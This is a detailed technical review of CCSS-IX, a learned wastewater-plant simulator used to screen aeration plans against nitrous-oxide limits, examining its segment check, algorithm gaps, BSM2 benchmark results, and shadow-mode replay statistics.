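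The plan passed the support check, so a gate that used only that check and the uninterrupted rollout would have approved it. The largest jump was a change in aeration at step 6. When the software cut the plan there, the predicted peak rose above the limit, and the gate refused the plan. The segmented prediction was 8% below the true peak, compared with 29% for the uninterrupted rollout.

A simple safety margin that lowered the limit by 9%, to 0.0423, would also have made the gate refuse this plan, without any extra rollouts. The segment check is worth its added complexity only if it catches more unsafe plans than a margin that causes the same number of needless refusals.

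### Reading a witness

When the segment check overturns an approval, the operator receives a witness, which consists of the segmented rollout with the highest peak and the contributions that CCSS-IX calculates at that peak. These contributions come from the model's equation for each step:

change in z = A z + B u + E w + d + h

The model derives its predicted sensor readings from the hidden state z. A z is the effect of the tank's current condition, B u is the effect of the planned controls, and E w is the effect of the disturbances. The sum also includes a constant d and the curves in h, one for each variable. Simethy and colleagues also tried an opaque correction term but left it out of the main version.

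The coefficients vary with the operating context. For example, A is a fixed matrix plus four adjustments, which the model weights according to current conditions. On an artificial two-variable system whose true law varied in this way, the adjustable version reduced the error from 0.583 to 0.089. This confirms that training can recover such a law where one exists, but a real plant may not follow one. The adjustments also make the model harder to interpret. At Agtrup they were about three times as large as the fixed part, so an engineer has to look up the coefficients for the specific moment being examined.

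In the published example, Simethy and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the aeration change at step 6, acting through the control term. The witness does not establish this. Both rollouts contain the same controls, so if B were constant, B u would be identical in both at every step. The difference must come from the state or from coefficients that change with context. The largest term at the peak helps explain why the predicted value is high, but it may be just as large in the uninterrupted rollout. Comparing the terms in the two rollouts step by step after the cut would better explain the disagreement. The cut in a witness will also always coincide with a sharp change in the inputs, because the software makes cuts nowhere else.

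#### The learned links and known biology

An attribution is useful only if the model's links resemble those in the plant. Simethy and colleagues expected eight links from the literature, and six of them reached their 5% threshold.

| Expected link at Avedøre | Share of largest influence | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen → ammonium | 22.3% | Yes |
| Oxygen → nitrate | 19.2% | Yes |
| Oxygen → nitrous oxide | 12.3% | Yes |
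| Nitrate → ammonium | 8.2% | Yes |
| Ammonium → nitrate | 5.7% | Yes |
| Ammonium → oxygen | 4.2% | No |
| Nitrate → nitrous oxide | 4.0% | No |
| Nitrous oxide → nitrous oxide | 100% | Yes |

The last link only means that nitrous oxide persists from one step to the next, which almost any model would learn. Excluding it, the model recovered five of seven links. Ammonium's effect on nitrate, the result of the plant's main reaction, barely passed. One of the two missed links is the conversion of nitrate to nitrous oxide in the airless phase, which matters for a gate with a nitrous-oxide limit. Simethy and colleagues write that slightly higher thresholds would recover both missing links, but the threshold would have to be lower.

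The test also does not detect strong links that should not be there. Most of the strongest links in the model run from nitrous oxide to nitrate, ammonium and suspended solids, although nitrous oxide is a minor by-product and has little direct effect on any of them. These links may come from how the variables are scaled, or they may appear because nitrous oxide tends to rise under the same conditions that change the others.

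#### Explaining nitrous-oxide spikes

Simethy and colleagues also broke down the model's predictions at 24 nitrous-oxide spikes. The state term was largest in 13, the control term in six and the disturbance term in five. In a separate spike in April 2024, nitrous oxide itself contributed most, which explains little except that the level was already high. Among the controls, the oxygen setpoint contributed most, at +0.263.

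They consider this consistent with low oxygen promoting nitrous oxide. But the model standardises its inputs, so a low setpoint with a negative coefficient and a high setpoint with a positive one would both give a positive product. An engineer would need to see the coefficient to tell these cases apart. The published figures for this spike also conflict, since temperature alone contributes 0.236 while all the disturbances together contribute 0.21.

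Another measure, the Causal Isolation Index, tracks whether other variables changed before a spike. It linked 112 of 124 spikes (90%) to earlier changes. However, a spike counted as linked if the index rose more than one standard deviation above its mean at any point in the previous 60 steps. If smoothing over five steps leaves about 12 independent values in that period, normally distributed noise alone would meet this threshold 87% of the time.

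Simethy and colleagues call their spike attributions "model-relative hypotheses, not proof of physical causality". Engineers should treat a witness the same way. It can suggest which part of a plan to examine, but it is not enough reason on its own to redesign the plan.

### Four outcomes and the gaps in the printed algorithm

CCSS-IX combines the support and segment checks into four outcomes. "Accept" means the plan passed both checks, and "abstain" means the software withholds approval. "Reopen" recovers a plan that failed the support check but whose rollouts agree about as closely as those from ordinary operation. "Witness" withdraws an approval and shows the operator the rollout that contradicts it.

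The printed algorithm does not fully match these descriptions. It first marks a plan as unsupported if its support score exceeds the 90% quantile of the calibration scores. It then reopens that plan if the spread between its predicted peaks is within the calibration range and its support score is no higher than the same 90% quantile. An unsupported plan cannot meet the second condition, so the algorithm as printed can never reopen a plan.

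The other gap is more dangerous because the algorithm accepts supported plans whose uninterrupted rollout itself breaks the limit. For a supported plan, it returns a witness only if the uninterrupted rollout is below the limit and a segmented one is above it. In every other case it returns "accept".

| Support check | Uninterrupted rollout | Segmented rollouts | Printed outcome | Outcome a gate needs |
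|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Below limit | All below | Accept | Accept |
| Passed | Below limit | At least one above | Witness | Refuse, with witness |
| Passed | Above limit | Any | Accept | Refuse |
| Failed | Below limit | Any | Abstain | Refuse or send to an engineer |
| Failed | Above limit | Any | Abstain | Refuse |

As written, the stricter rule, which Simethy and colleagues call a certificate, has the same problem. It accepts a supported plan if the rollouts all fall on the same side of the limit, even if all four exceed it. The researchers may have intended the algorithm only for plans the model had already predicted to be safe, but the printed version takes any plan as input.

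These are probably errors in the write-up, at least in part. Reopening increased the number of accepted plans in the Agtrup results, so the software behind those results must use a different rule from the printed one. Simethy and colleagues intend to release their code when the paper is accepted, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public code or corrected version to settle the question. A plant building a gate from the published algorithm would have to fix both gaps first.

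The safest fix is to refuse any plan if any of its four rollouts exceeds the limit, and to consider support only after that check. This would also close a third gap, which would appear if someone repaired only the reopening rule. The reopening branch never compares the predictions with the limit. If the limit were 5 and all four peaks lay between 5.5 and 5.6, the spread would be small and the plan could be reopened.

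Reopening also needs a second, looser support bound. With 64 calibration windows, the 90% bound is the 59th smallest score and the loosest available is the 64th, which leaves little room between them. Dropping the looser bound would admit plans entirely unlike past operation merely because the model's rollouts agree.

### How a wrong model can pass

A correct model predicts the same result whether a plan is simulated in one rollout or in segments, but so do many wrong models. Suppose a model has learned that each extra unit of air raises ammonium by 0.5 milligrams per litre every hour, when air actually lowers it. For one extra unit of air, a six-hour rollout predicts a rise of 3 milligrams per litre, and two three-hour segments predict rises of 1.5 each. The totals match, so the check misses the error. A model with the reversed oxygen response seen in CCSS-RS could pass in the same way.

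*Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) reports that inconsistency closely follows the training error when a model's form suits the true equations. Shikhman tested how well inconsistency predicts rollout error, using small neural networks trained on two physics problems, the spread of heat and the Burgers equation (a simple model of fluid flow). The rank correlation across all models and problems was 0.635, but part of that comes from differences between models. On the Burgers equation, the correlation was only 0.158 for a Fourier neural operator and 0.414 for a convolutional network. These lower figures are more relevant to a gate, because it uses one model to judge many plans.

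Training can weaken the signal further. CCSS-IX inherits a training penalty on inconsistent rollouts from CCSS-RS. *DUE* (2025), a software library for learning unknown equations, includes a similar penalty that pushes one-step and two-step predictions of the same state towards each other. In *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026), the model's own predictions supply part of the training target for consistency. None of these penalties adds information about the real system, so two predictions can come to agree on a wrong value. If training had moved both peaks in the BSM2 example to 0.045, the gate would have approved the plan even though the plan's true peak was still 0.0599.

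The penalty may still be worth having, since removing it made CCSS-RS less accurate. Shikhman, however, found no reliable benefit from such a penalty. Average rollout error was slightly higher with it, but the confidence interval included both improvement and harm. Developers could measure the trade-off by training CCSS-IX with and without the penalty and comparing how many unsafe approvals the segment check catches.

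The way the cuts are chosen could also let gradual changes escape the check. In the earlier example, lowering the setpoint by 0.5 in one step counted as a jump of 5. Spread evenly over 21 steps, the same change counts as about 0.24 per step, so ordinary variation in the inflow could easily outrank it and move the cuts elsewhere. The smoothed setpoint plan that CCSS-RS ranked first used this kind of 21-step average in place of sharp steps. Simethy and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could evade the check by avoiding sharp changes. An optimiser could do the same without anyone intending it, because it keeps whichever plans pass.

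A cut may also come too early to matter. The hidden state at Avedøre returns to normal with time constants of roughly 4 to 97 minutes. If a cut changes only the state at that moment, less than 5% of even the slowest-decaying difference remains after five hours, so three cuts during a morning would reveal little about a peak that night.

Trying more cut positions would help expose unstable approvals. A 16-step plan has only 15 positions for a single cut, so the software could try them all. Doing the same for a 1,000-step plan would take 999 rollouts, or about 20 minutes at the speed of CCSS-RS. Each additional rollout also adds a chance that the model wrongly predicts a safe plan will cross the limit, so needless refusals would rise.

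### Searching for failures outside the proposed plan

The segment check keeps the operator's plan fixed and changes how the model simulates it. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) instead searches for new inputs that make a system violate its specification. The method fits a neural network to a few recorded runs, converts the network into a formula, and uses an optimiser to find the input for which the formula predicts the worst violation. It then tries that input on the actual system. If the system does not violate the specification, the method adds the new run to the training data and searches again.

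They tested the method on a simulated magnet that a neural-network controller holds in the air. One requirement was that the magnet settle near its target within two seconds of a disturbance. With the looser of two tolerances, which is harder to violate, the method found a failure in all ten attempts, after an average of 2.4 experiments. The best competing tool needed 31 or 534, depending on the type of input allowed. On a third requirement, the method found a failure in only six of ten attempts within its budget of ten experiments. The same competitor found one every time but needed 165 to 192 experiments.

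Unlike CCSS-IX, Kötz and colleagues run a trial on the actual system, so they can tell a real failure from a modelling error and use the error to improve the model. A witness from CCSS-IX shows only that the model's predictions are inconsistent with each other. No treatment plant would carry out a plan designed to violate its permit, but engineers could search for such plans using BSM2. They could also search the learned simulator to see whether a small change to an approved plan, or a slightly larger inflow than forecast, would break the permit limit. That search would still miss any danger that the simulator does not represent.

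Plant records can expose some of those errors. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) treats a twin's accuracy as a causal question. The 2023 version shows that observational records cannot certify a twin without strong assumptions, such as the absence of unmeasured confounding, but can sometimes prove it wrong. The method calculates the range of average outcomes consistent with the records, whatever the hidden causes, and rejects the twin if its prediction falls outside that range.

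Suppose ammonium always lies between 0 and 12 milligrams per litre, and the plant used a plan in 40% of similar situations, with ammonium averaging 3 in those cases. If the plant had used the plan every time, the average would lie between 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.4. A twin that predicts an average of 9 is wrong, even if confounding affects the records. But the range is wide, and wider still for plans the plant has seldom used. This check could expose a gross error that all four CCSS-IX rollouts share, but probably not a reversed response to a small change in the oxygen setpoint.

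## Tests against a simulated plant with known outcomes

Plant records contain outcomes only for plans that were carried out, but a mechanistic simulator can produce outcomes for untried plans, even reckless ones. Simethy and colleagues used the BSM2 virtual plant this way to judge the verdicts of CCSS-IX. They call BSM2 an "oracle" because the test treats its results as the truth.

The test plans run for 12, 16 or 24 steps, but the paper does not give the length of a step. If each step is 15 minutes, the interval of the benchmark's influent data, the plans last three, four or six hours, far less than the 33-hour rollouts at Avedøre.

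### The nitrous-oxide equations behind the verdicts

The tests apply a limit on nitrous oxide, which BSM2's standard biological model does not simulate. Simethy and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but in the main text they do not name the equations they used to fill it. The obvious candidate is BSM2G, a version of the benchmark that tracks greenhouse gases. *Including greenhouse gas emissions during benchmarking of wastewater treatment plant control strategies* (Flores, Corrominas and colleagues, 2011) used it to compare control strategies. Simethy and colleagues cite that paper as motivation but do not say that they used its model.

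Flores-Alsina, Arnell and colleagues (2014), in *Balancing effluent quality, economic cost and greenhouse gas emissions during the evaluation*, describe how BSM2G produces the gas. Standard ASM1 has a single group of nitrifying bacteria and combines nitrite with nitrate. BSM2G has one group that turns ammonium into nitrite and another that turns nitrite into nitrate. It also splits denitrification into four steps, each with its own rate:

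nitrate → nitrite → nitric oxide → nitrous oxide → nitrogen gas

The bacteria that oxidise ammonium can also make nitrous oxide from nitrite. When oxygen is short, nitrite builds up and more nitrous oxide forms.

The model leaves out a second route, in which bacteria release nitrous oxide while oxidising hydroxylamine, an intermediate between ammonium and nitrite. It also predicts lower emissions in cold weather, although measurements at real plants conflict on whether winter emissions are higher or lower. In 2014 researchers were still validating the equations against data from full-scale plants.

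The choice of equations could change whether a plan counts as safe. Snip, Boiocchi and colleagues (2014), in *Challenges encountered when expanding activated sludge models*, put four nitrous-oxide models into BSM1, the smaller predecessor of BSM2, and found large differences in the amount emitted. In the BSM2 plan that failed when cut at step 6, the true peak was 0.0599 and the limit was 0.0465. If another set of equations gave a peak 23% lower, the peak would be under the limit, and the segment check's correct refusal would become a mistake.

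### Less air, more nitrous oxide

Flores-Alsina and colleagues simulated a year of plant operation at oxygen setpoints between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre. The lowest setpoint reduced electricity use but increased ammonium, nitrite and nitrous oxide, as well as total greenhouse-gas emissions. The highest setpoint increased running costs and reduced total emissions.

The balance depends partly on the source of the electricity and on the ammonium load. With the current warming factor of 273, one extra kilogram of nitrous oxide cancels the climate benefit of saving about 590 kilowatt-hours at the European average the paper quotes (0.462 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour), or about 290 with coal power (0.94 kilograms). Evening out the ammonium peaks cut emissions noticeably only when oxygen was very low, so a low oxygen setpoint that is safe at night, when the load is low, may be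 unsafe during the morning peak.

Simethy and colleagues ran 27 low-oxygen plans on BSM2, and 17 of them broke the nitrous-oxide limit. The uninterrupted rollout of CCSS-IX approved 15 of those 17. Only ten plans were safe, so at least 60% of the model's approvals were false-safe (15 of 25 if it approved all ten safe plans).

The unsafe plans also offered the largest savings in aeration energy, up to 7.02% against a median of 2.41% for the safe ones. (A figure caption calls 7.02% the median for unsafe plans instead of the maximum, which would make the difference larger.) If aeration uses half of a plant's electricity, the median safe plan saves about 1.2% of the total, which is a modest benefit for relying on a model that misses most of the unsafe plans.

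The model also seems to underestimate peaks systematically. If it overestimated them as often as it underestimated them, it would approve at most about half of the unsafe plans. With independent errors, it would then approve 15 or more out of 17 about once in 800 tests, but the plans probably share some errors, which makes the result less surprising. A simple way to correct a consistent underestimate is to measure its usual size on calibration plans and lower the limit by that amount. Simethy and colleagues do not report trying this.

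### How much the segment check catches

The largest BSM2 test pools results from 16 seeds on low-oxygen plans of 16 steps. Screening with uninterrupted rollouts approved 840 plans, 187 of which were unsafe. Simethy and colleagues compared several ways of cutting the rollouts. Their main method cuts at the sharpest changes in the controls or disturbances. The others cut at the midpoint, at random places, or where an active search finds that a cut brings the predicted peak closest to the limit or furthest over it.

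| Where the rollout is cut | Unsafe approvals caught (of 187) | Safe plans blocked (of 653) | Unsafe share of remaining approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0 | 0 | 22.3% |
| Midpoint | 20 | 9 | 20.6% |
| Random places | 19 | 6 | 20.6% |
| Sharpest changes | 93 | 16 | 12.9% |
| Active search | 130 | 20 | 8.3% |

The main method caught half of the unsafe approvals and blocked 2.5% of the safe plans. Of the 731 approvals that remained, 94 were unsafe, so an operator who acted on all 731 would still break the limit about one time in eight.

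The main method caught 4.65 times as many unsafe approvals as the midpoint cut, which is the comparison featured in the abstract. However, the midpoint method adds only one rollout, while the main method adds three and so has more chances to find a peak above the limit. Random cuts are a fairer comparison because they also add three. They caught 19 unsafe approvals, so the position of the cuts clearly mattered in this test. The table has no row for a lowered limit, which is the comparison a plant would most need before adopting the more complicated check.

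A plant could probably use the active search, although Simethy and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. There are only 575 ways to place one, two or three cuts in a 16-step plan, and simulating them all at the speed of CCSS-RS would take about 11 seconds. The search caught 37 more unsafe plans than the main method and blocked only four more safe ones.

The share of false alarms depends on how many unsafe plans operators submit. If 5% of the model's approvals were unsafe instead of 22%, the main method would reduce the unsafe share to 2.6%, but about half of the plans it blocked would be safe. Operators who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

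#### How many separate plans?

Simethy and colleagues report a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²² for the difference between the main method and the midpoint cut. They call this the worst case, but it rests on the assumption most favourable to the main method. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the plans on which two methods disagree, and assumed that the main method caught all 20 of the plans that the midpoint cut caught. That leaves 73 disagreements, all in favour of the main method. If the two methods had caught entirely different plans, the split would have been 93 to 20 and the p-value about 2 × 10⁻¹².

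That is still tiny, but both figures treat the 187 approvals as independent. The approvals average about 12 per seed, and the test with 27 plans produced 15 false-safe approvals, so many of the 187 may be repeat verdicts on the same plans. In the extreme case, all 16 seeds would give identical verdicts on the same 12 plans. The main method would then catch six and the midpoint cut would catch one, and the p-value could be as high as 0.06 even if that one plan was among the six. The strength of the evidence probably lies between this extreme and full independence. Simethy and colleagues could resolve this by reporting the number of distinct plans and resampling whole plans instead of individual verdicts.

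#### The failure at 24 steps

With plans of 24 steps, the main method caught none of 194 unsafe approvals. The active search caught 48, or 25%, compared with 70% at 16 steps. The cuts that exposed those 48 plans did not fall at the sharpest changes in the inputs. For the other 146, the search found no cut that raised the predicted peak above the limit. The model was wrong about these plans in a consistent way, so better placement of the cuts would probably not help.

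Simethy and colleagues report this failure and consider the method validated only up to 16 steps. Because it caught half of the unsafe approvals at 16 steps and none at 24, it needs a new test at any longer horizon. Avedøre's 1,000-step rollouts are more than 60 times as long as the validated range.

### Choosing one plan from a group

In a separate test with 12-step plans, each policy had to choose one plan from each of three groups. The support-only policy chose the most familiar plan, and the unfiltered policy chose the one with the best predicted outcome.

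| Policy | Unsafe choices | 95% interval for unsafe rate | Mean regret (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 of 3 | 1–91% | 1.983 |
| Support check only | 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 2.661 |
| Support and segment checks | 0 of 3 | 0–71% | 2.984 |
| Both checks, with reopening | 0 of 3 | 0–71% | 2.912 |
| Refuse every plan | None chosen | – | 3.201 |

The reopening rule led to no unsafe choices in the three test groups, but with so few groups the true unsafe rate could be as high as 71%, as Simethy and colleagues acknowledge. The abstract nevertheless says that the rule "eliminates unsafe chosen actions" on this test. The difference between three unsafe choices and none is also weak evidence, because if two equally risky policies disagreed in all three groups, one of them would make all three unsafe choices a quarter of the time. With 16-step plans, the policies that used both checks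 still chose unsafe plans a third of the time.

The regret scores rank unsafe policies above safe ones. The unfiltered policy has the lowest regret despite an unsafe rate of one third. Support-only screening, which chose an unsafe plan every time, also scores better than the two policies that never did. This test must use a different scale from the paper's headline comparisons, because their penalty of 4 per unsafe choice would give support-only screening a regret of at least 4. An extra penalty of about 2.8 per unsafe choice would be enough to put the reopening rule first. On the published scale, the two policies with no unsafe choices do only 7–9% better than refusing every plan.

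Support-only screening failed because the most familiar plans in these groups were aggressive cuts in oxygen. That familiarity depends on how the researchers generated the simulated records. Operators at a real plant usually avoid such cuts, so familiar plans there should be safer. The result still gives a concrete case in which the most familiar plan is the dangerous one.

### Other learned models on simulated plants

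Other recent studies use the benchmark plants to test predictions or controllers, but do not measure how often a model wrongly approves a plan. Huang, Mousavi and colleagues (*Data-driven modelling of N2O production in wastewater processes using neural ordinary differential*, 2026) trained a neural network to predict reaction rates in a version of BSM1 with nitrous-oxide equations. The benchmark provides two-week influent files for dry, rainy and stormy weather. They trained the network on one kind of weather and tested it on the second week of another.

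| Training weather | Test weather | Nitrous-oxide RMSE (mg N/L) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Dry | 0.00038 |
| Rain | Storm | 0.00034 |
| Dry | Rain | 0.00235 |
| Dry | Storm | 0.00195 |

On the storm file, the model trained in dry weather had nearly six times the error of the one trained in rain. The rain file begins with a dry week, so the model trained on it had data from both conditions. This also makes its good result in dry weather less impressive.

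A smaller version with seven inputs, closer to what a real plant can measure, had an error of only 0.0001. But the researchers trained it on one dry week and tested it on the next, so the result does not apply to storms. All these tests kept the standard control settings. The same set-up could test screening if the researchers also varied the oxygen setpoint and checked whether the model correctly predicted the effect.

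Studies of controllers often leave nitrous oxide out altogether. *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025) tests a learned controller on BSM1, with its 145 state variables, and scores it by

cost = effluent quality index + 0.3 × operating cost index

In the standard benchmark, the quality index adds up the pollution in the outgoing water, and the cost index covers items such as energy, chemicals and sludge. The BSM2 controller that Neto and colleagues built has targets for suspended solids, organic matter, total nitrogen and energy. Neither set of measures includes nitrous oxide, so a controller judged by either one could use less air and emit more nitrous oxide without any direct penalty. A good score is therefore no evidence that a low-oxygen plan would meet a nitrous-oxide limit.

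### From the simulated plant to a real one

BSM2 differs from Avedøre in ways that could change the results. Its water flows through two unaerated tanks and then three aerated ones, while Avedøre switches the air on and off in the same tank. The concentrations may also be very different. Huang and colleagues give a figure of around 0.001 milligrams per litre for nitrous oxide in wastewater simulations, whereas one spike at Avedøre reached 1.145 milligrams per litre. Simethy and colleagues give no unit for their BSM2 limit of 0.0465, but if it is also in milligrams per litre, that spike was about 25 times the limit.

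In most respects a simulated plant is also easier to model than a real one. BSM2 can include sensor noise and delays, but its equations stay fixed unless someone changes them, and it doesn't have unrecorded losses of bacteria like the one at Veas, where they disappeared with the clay pellets. Failing on BSM2 therefore counts against a model more than passing counts in its favor. The 15 missed plans and the collapse at 24 steps should weigh heavily against using CCSS-IX as a gate for low-oxygen plans until a new version passes the same tests.

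Researchers could make the simulated test harder by adding sensor drift, changing the growth rates between training and testing, and running every plan under several sets of nitrous-oxide equations. A plan would count as safe only if it stayed within the limit under every set. The results would then depend less on any one model, although all the models could still omit the same biological process.

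A plant with a well-calibrated mechanistic model could also use it inside the gate. *Helix-FNO* proposes using a fast emulator to discard most candidate plans and the mechanistic model to simulate the few that remain. The mechanistic model also takes over when several copies of the emulator give conflicting predictions. Each mechanistic run takes seconds to minutes, which is practical for a handful of plans. The second stage can reject unsafe plans that the emulator passed, but it cannot recover safe ones that the emulator discarded.

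Because the emulator learns from the mechanistic model, it shares that model's errors. A simulator trained on plant records would provide a more independent second prediction. The gate could then require both models to predict that a plan is safe, so an unsafe plan would pass only if both were wrong.

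## Replaying plant records in shadow mode

BSM2 can supply an outcome for any plan, but that outcome is simulated. Simethy and colleagues therefore also ran the CCSS-IX checks on stored records from Avedøre and Agtrup and compared the verdicts with the sensor readings that followed. They call this a shadow-mode replay. Unlike in a live shadow trial, the software processed the records long after the events, and no operator was proposing plans.

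### The protocol

The researchers split each plant's record by time into training, calibration and test blocks. At Avedøre, the calibration and test blocks each contain 64 windows. For each test window, the software saves its verdict before the scoring step reads the recorded outcome.

Each of these rules prevents a kind of cheating. With a random split, the model could train on the hours just before and after a test window. If the cut-offs were adjustable, the researchers could tune them until the results looked good. Simethy and colleagues say they tuned no threshold on the test data after selecting the "canonical rows", the results they report as final. That wording leaves open how many versions they tried before the selection. They plan to release the decision logs when the paper is accepted, which would let others check.

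The main text also gives no numerical limit for either plant, describing the limit only as a proxy for water quality, safety or risk, and it omits the spacing of the windows. Both details affect the results. The 64 Avedøre windows cover about 89 days if each lasts 1,000 steps and none overlap, but they could all cover the same storm if they start a few steps apart.

### Counting the mistakes

The replay scores each rule by its regret:

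regret = c × (unsafe plans approved) + (safe plans refused)

The weight c is the number of missed opportunities considered as bad as one unsafe approval. The main results use c = 4. The paper reports regret at weights of 2, 4 and 8 but not the underlying counts, so the last two columns below are inferred.

| Plant and rule | Regret at c = 4 | Unsafe approvals, share of all cases | Unsafe plans approved (inferred) | Safe plans refused (inferred) |
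|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avedøre, support check only | 68 | 26.6% | 17 of 64 | 0 |
| Avedøre, both checks | 39 | 4.7% | 3 of 64 | 27 |
| Avedøre, both checks with reopening | 39 | 4.7% | 3 of 64 | 27 |
| Agtrup, support check only | 10 | 8.3% | 2 of 24 | 2 |
| Agtrup, both checks | 7 | 0% | 0 of 24 | 7 |
| Agtrup, both checks with reopening | 5 | 0% | 0 of 24 | 5 |

With both checks at Avedøre, regret is 33, 39 and 51 at the three weights. It rises by 3 for each unit of weight, so there were three unsafe approvals, and the remaining 27 points come from refusing safe plans. Three out of 64 is 4.7%, which matches the published rate. The other rows fit equally well.

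#### Avedøre

Adding the segment check prevented 14 unsafe approvals and caused 27 needless refusals. The check is therefore worthwhile only if an unsafe approval is more than 27/14, or about 1.9, times as harmful as a needless refusal. Most plants would probably accept this trade-off, since a needless refusal may mean losing only a few hours of slightly cheaper aeration.

But a high weight on unsafe approvals also favours refusing every plan, a rule that the replay table leaves out. The support check alone approved 17 unsafe plans, so at most 47 of the 64 plans were safe, and refusing them all would give a regret of at most 47 at any weight. With both checks, regret at weight c is 3c + 27, which exceeds 47 once c passes 6.7. At a weight of 8 it is 51, so a plant would have done better to refuse every plan. The paper nevertheless lists reopening, which ties with the stricter rule at Avedøre,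 as the best policy at that weight.

If a safe plan saves 300 kilowatt-hours at €0.10 each, it saves €30. An unsafe approval then costs €120 at a weight of 4 and €200 at a weight of 6.7. The Avedøre evidence does not support using this gate at a plant that considers a permit breach or a burst of nitrous oxide worse than that.

By the same counts, the gate with both checks approved at most 20 safe plans and three unsafe ones, so at least 13% of its approvals were unsafe. The published figure of 4.7% is lower because its denominator is all 64 cases, including those the gate refused.

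It is also uncertain how well the segment check separated unsafe plans from safe ones at Avedøre. It withdrew 41 approvals and caught 14 of the 17 unsafe plans. The assumption most favourable to the segment check is that the support check had passed all 64 plans. Even then, refusing 41 plans at random would catch 11 of the unsafe ones on average, and 14 or more about 6% of the time. The segment check also blocked at least 57% of the safe plans at Avedøre, compared with only 2.5% of the safe plans that the model had approved on BSM2. Either the model's rollouts are much less stable on real data or the replay windows are much longer than the BSM2 plans, and the published details are not enough to tell which.

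#### Agtrup

The published rates at Agtrup imply 24 cases, 20 safe and four unsafe. With both checks, the gate approved 13 plans, and reopening raised this to 15, all of them safe.

That is a good result on very few cases. The 95% interval for the rate of unsafe approvals runs from 0 to 14% of all cases, or from 0 to 22% of approvals. The share of unsafe plans that the gate would let through matters most for safety, but only four of the plans tested were unsafe. The gate caught all four, which is compatible with missing up to 60% of such plans in the long run.

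The stricter rule's weakness at Agtrup appears to come mostly from its segment check, which refused safe plans that had good support in the records. Simethy and colleagues instead attribute it to the rule discarding safe plans that lack support. But the support check alone refused only two safe plans, so the stricter rule's five additional refusals must come from the segment check. Reopening applies only to plans that fail the support check, so the two plans it recovered were probably the unsupported ones. It did not recover the other five.

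### Where the 43.6% comes from

According to the abstract, the reopening rule cuts regret across the two plants by 43.6%. This is the fall from 78 with the support check alone to 44 with the rule, at a weight of 4.

| Change in rule | Avedøre | Agtrup | Both plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the segment check | −29 | −3 | −32 |
| Adding reopening | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | −29 | −5 | −34 |

The paper calls this reduction "Agtrup-driven", but 29 of the 34 points (85%) come from Avedøre. Only the two-point advantage of reopening over the stricter rule comes from Agtrup. The abstract also attributes the reduction to the wrong part of the system, since the segment check accounts for 32 of the 34 points and reopening for two.

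The percentage also depends heavily on the chosen weight. It is 5% at a weight of 2 and 64% at a weight of 8. At a weight of 1, the extra checks would make things worse, because the inferred counts give a regret of 35 for the full set of checks and 21 for the support check alone. A plant should work out its own weight before looking at any of these percentages, and ask for the raw counts.

### Plans that nobody carried out

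A more basic limit is that the replay, like the accuracy tests, covers only plans that the plant carried out, however large the sample. If an operator had wanted an oxygen setpoint of 0.8 on a night when the plant ran at 1.0, the records would contain only the ammonium that followed at 1.0, so they could not show whether the gate would have been right to approve 0.8. The replay therefore tests the gate on the plant's usual plans, although operators would use the gate mainly for unusual ones.

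The replay also changes what "unsafe" means, because a plan counts as unsafe if the recorded values crossed the limit, even if a storm would have pushed them over it under any plan. At least 17 of the 64 Avedøre windows were unsafe in this sense, although they came from ordinary operation. Refusing those plans might not have kept the values within the limit, since the records don't show what would have happened under a different plan.

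A model that predicted the load well could therefore score perfectly in a replay without using the control plan. A model with the reversed oxygen response seen in CCSS-RS could also score well. Even so, the Avedøre gate approved three unsafe plans out of at most 23 approvals on the plant's own routine plans, and it will probably do worse on plans that depart further from routine.

### Estimating untried policies from old records

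Off-policy evaluation is a statistical method for getting more information out of such records. It uses data collected under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would have performed. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Carry out the operator's plan if the gate approves it, otherwise keep the current setpoint" is a policy, once someone specifies what operators would propose.

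The basic version reweights past outcomes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of learned control for process plants, gives the formula:

estimated value = average over past episodes of [ outcome × product over steps of π(u | x) / πβ(u | x) ]

Here π(u | x) is the probability that the new policy chooses action u in situation x, and πβ(u | x) is the probability that the old policy chose it. Suppose a plant chose a low oxygen setpoint at random on 30 of 300 dry nights, and the new policy would choose it every night. Those 30 nights each get a weight of 10 and the other 270 get zero, so the method estimates the new policy's breach rate from the 30 nights alone.

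*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives three assumptions that must hold. First, a recorded action must lead to the same outcome under the new policy as it did in the record. Second, the old policy must sometimes have taken the actions that the new one would take, which is called overlap or positivity. Third, once the analyst accounts for the recorded history, no hidden factor may affect both the choice of action and the outcome.

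*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating one policy requires data only along the path that the policy would follow. A plant that wants to test one modest change therefore does not need records of every possible plan to satisfy the overlap requirement.

#### How quickly the data run out

A long plan contains many decisions, and the records have to match all of them. At Avedøre, a 33-hour plan includes about 13 aeration phases. If a new policy has an independent 80% chance of matching the old one in each phase, only 5.5% of past windows will match in every phase. Two years of records contain about 530 separate 33-hour windows, so about 29 would match.

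Researchers measure this loss with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = 1 / (sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1)

If all n episodes have equal weight, the result is n. If one episode carries all the weight, it is 1.

Medical researchers have repeatedly met this problem because hospital records also show only the outcomes of treatments that doctors gave. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that records of 3,855 patients with sepsis gave an effective sample of only a few dozen for one treatment policy. It concludes that such methods will be most reliable for refining existing practice.

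The newer *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) had an even smaller effective sample size. It evaluated a policy that chooses drug and fluid doses every four hours. The effective sample size from 500 patients was 1.9, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. Even a model trained to imitate the doctors reached only 2.5, because small differences at each step multiply over a patient's stay.

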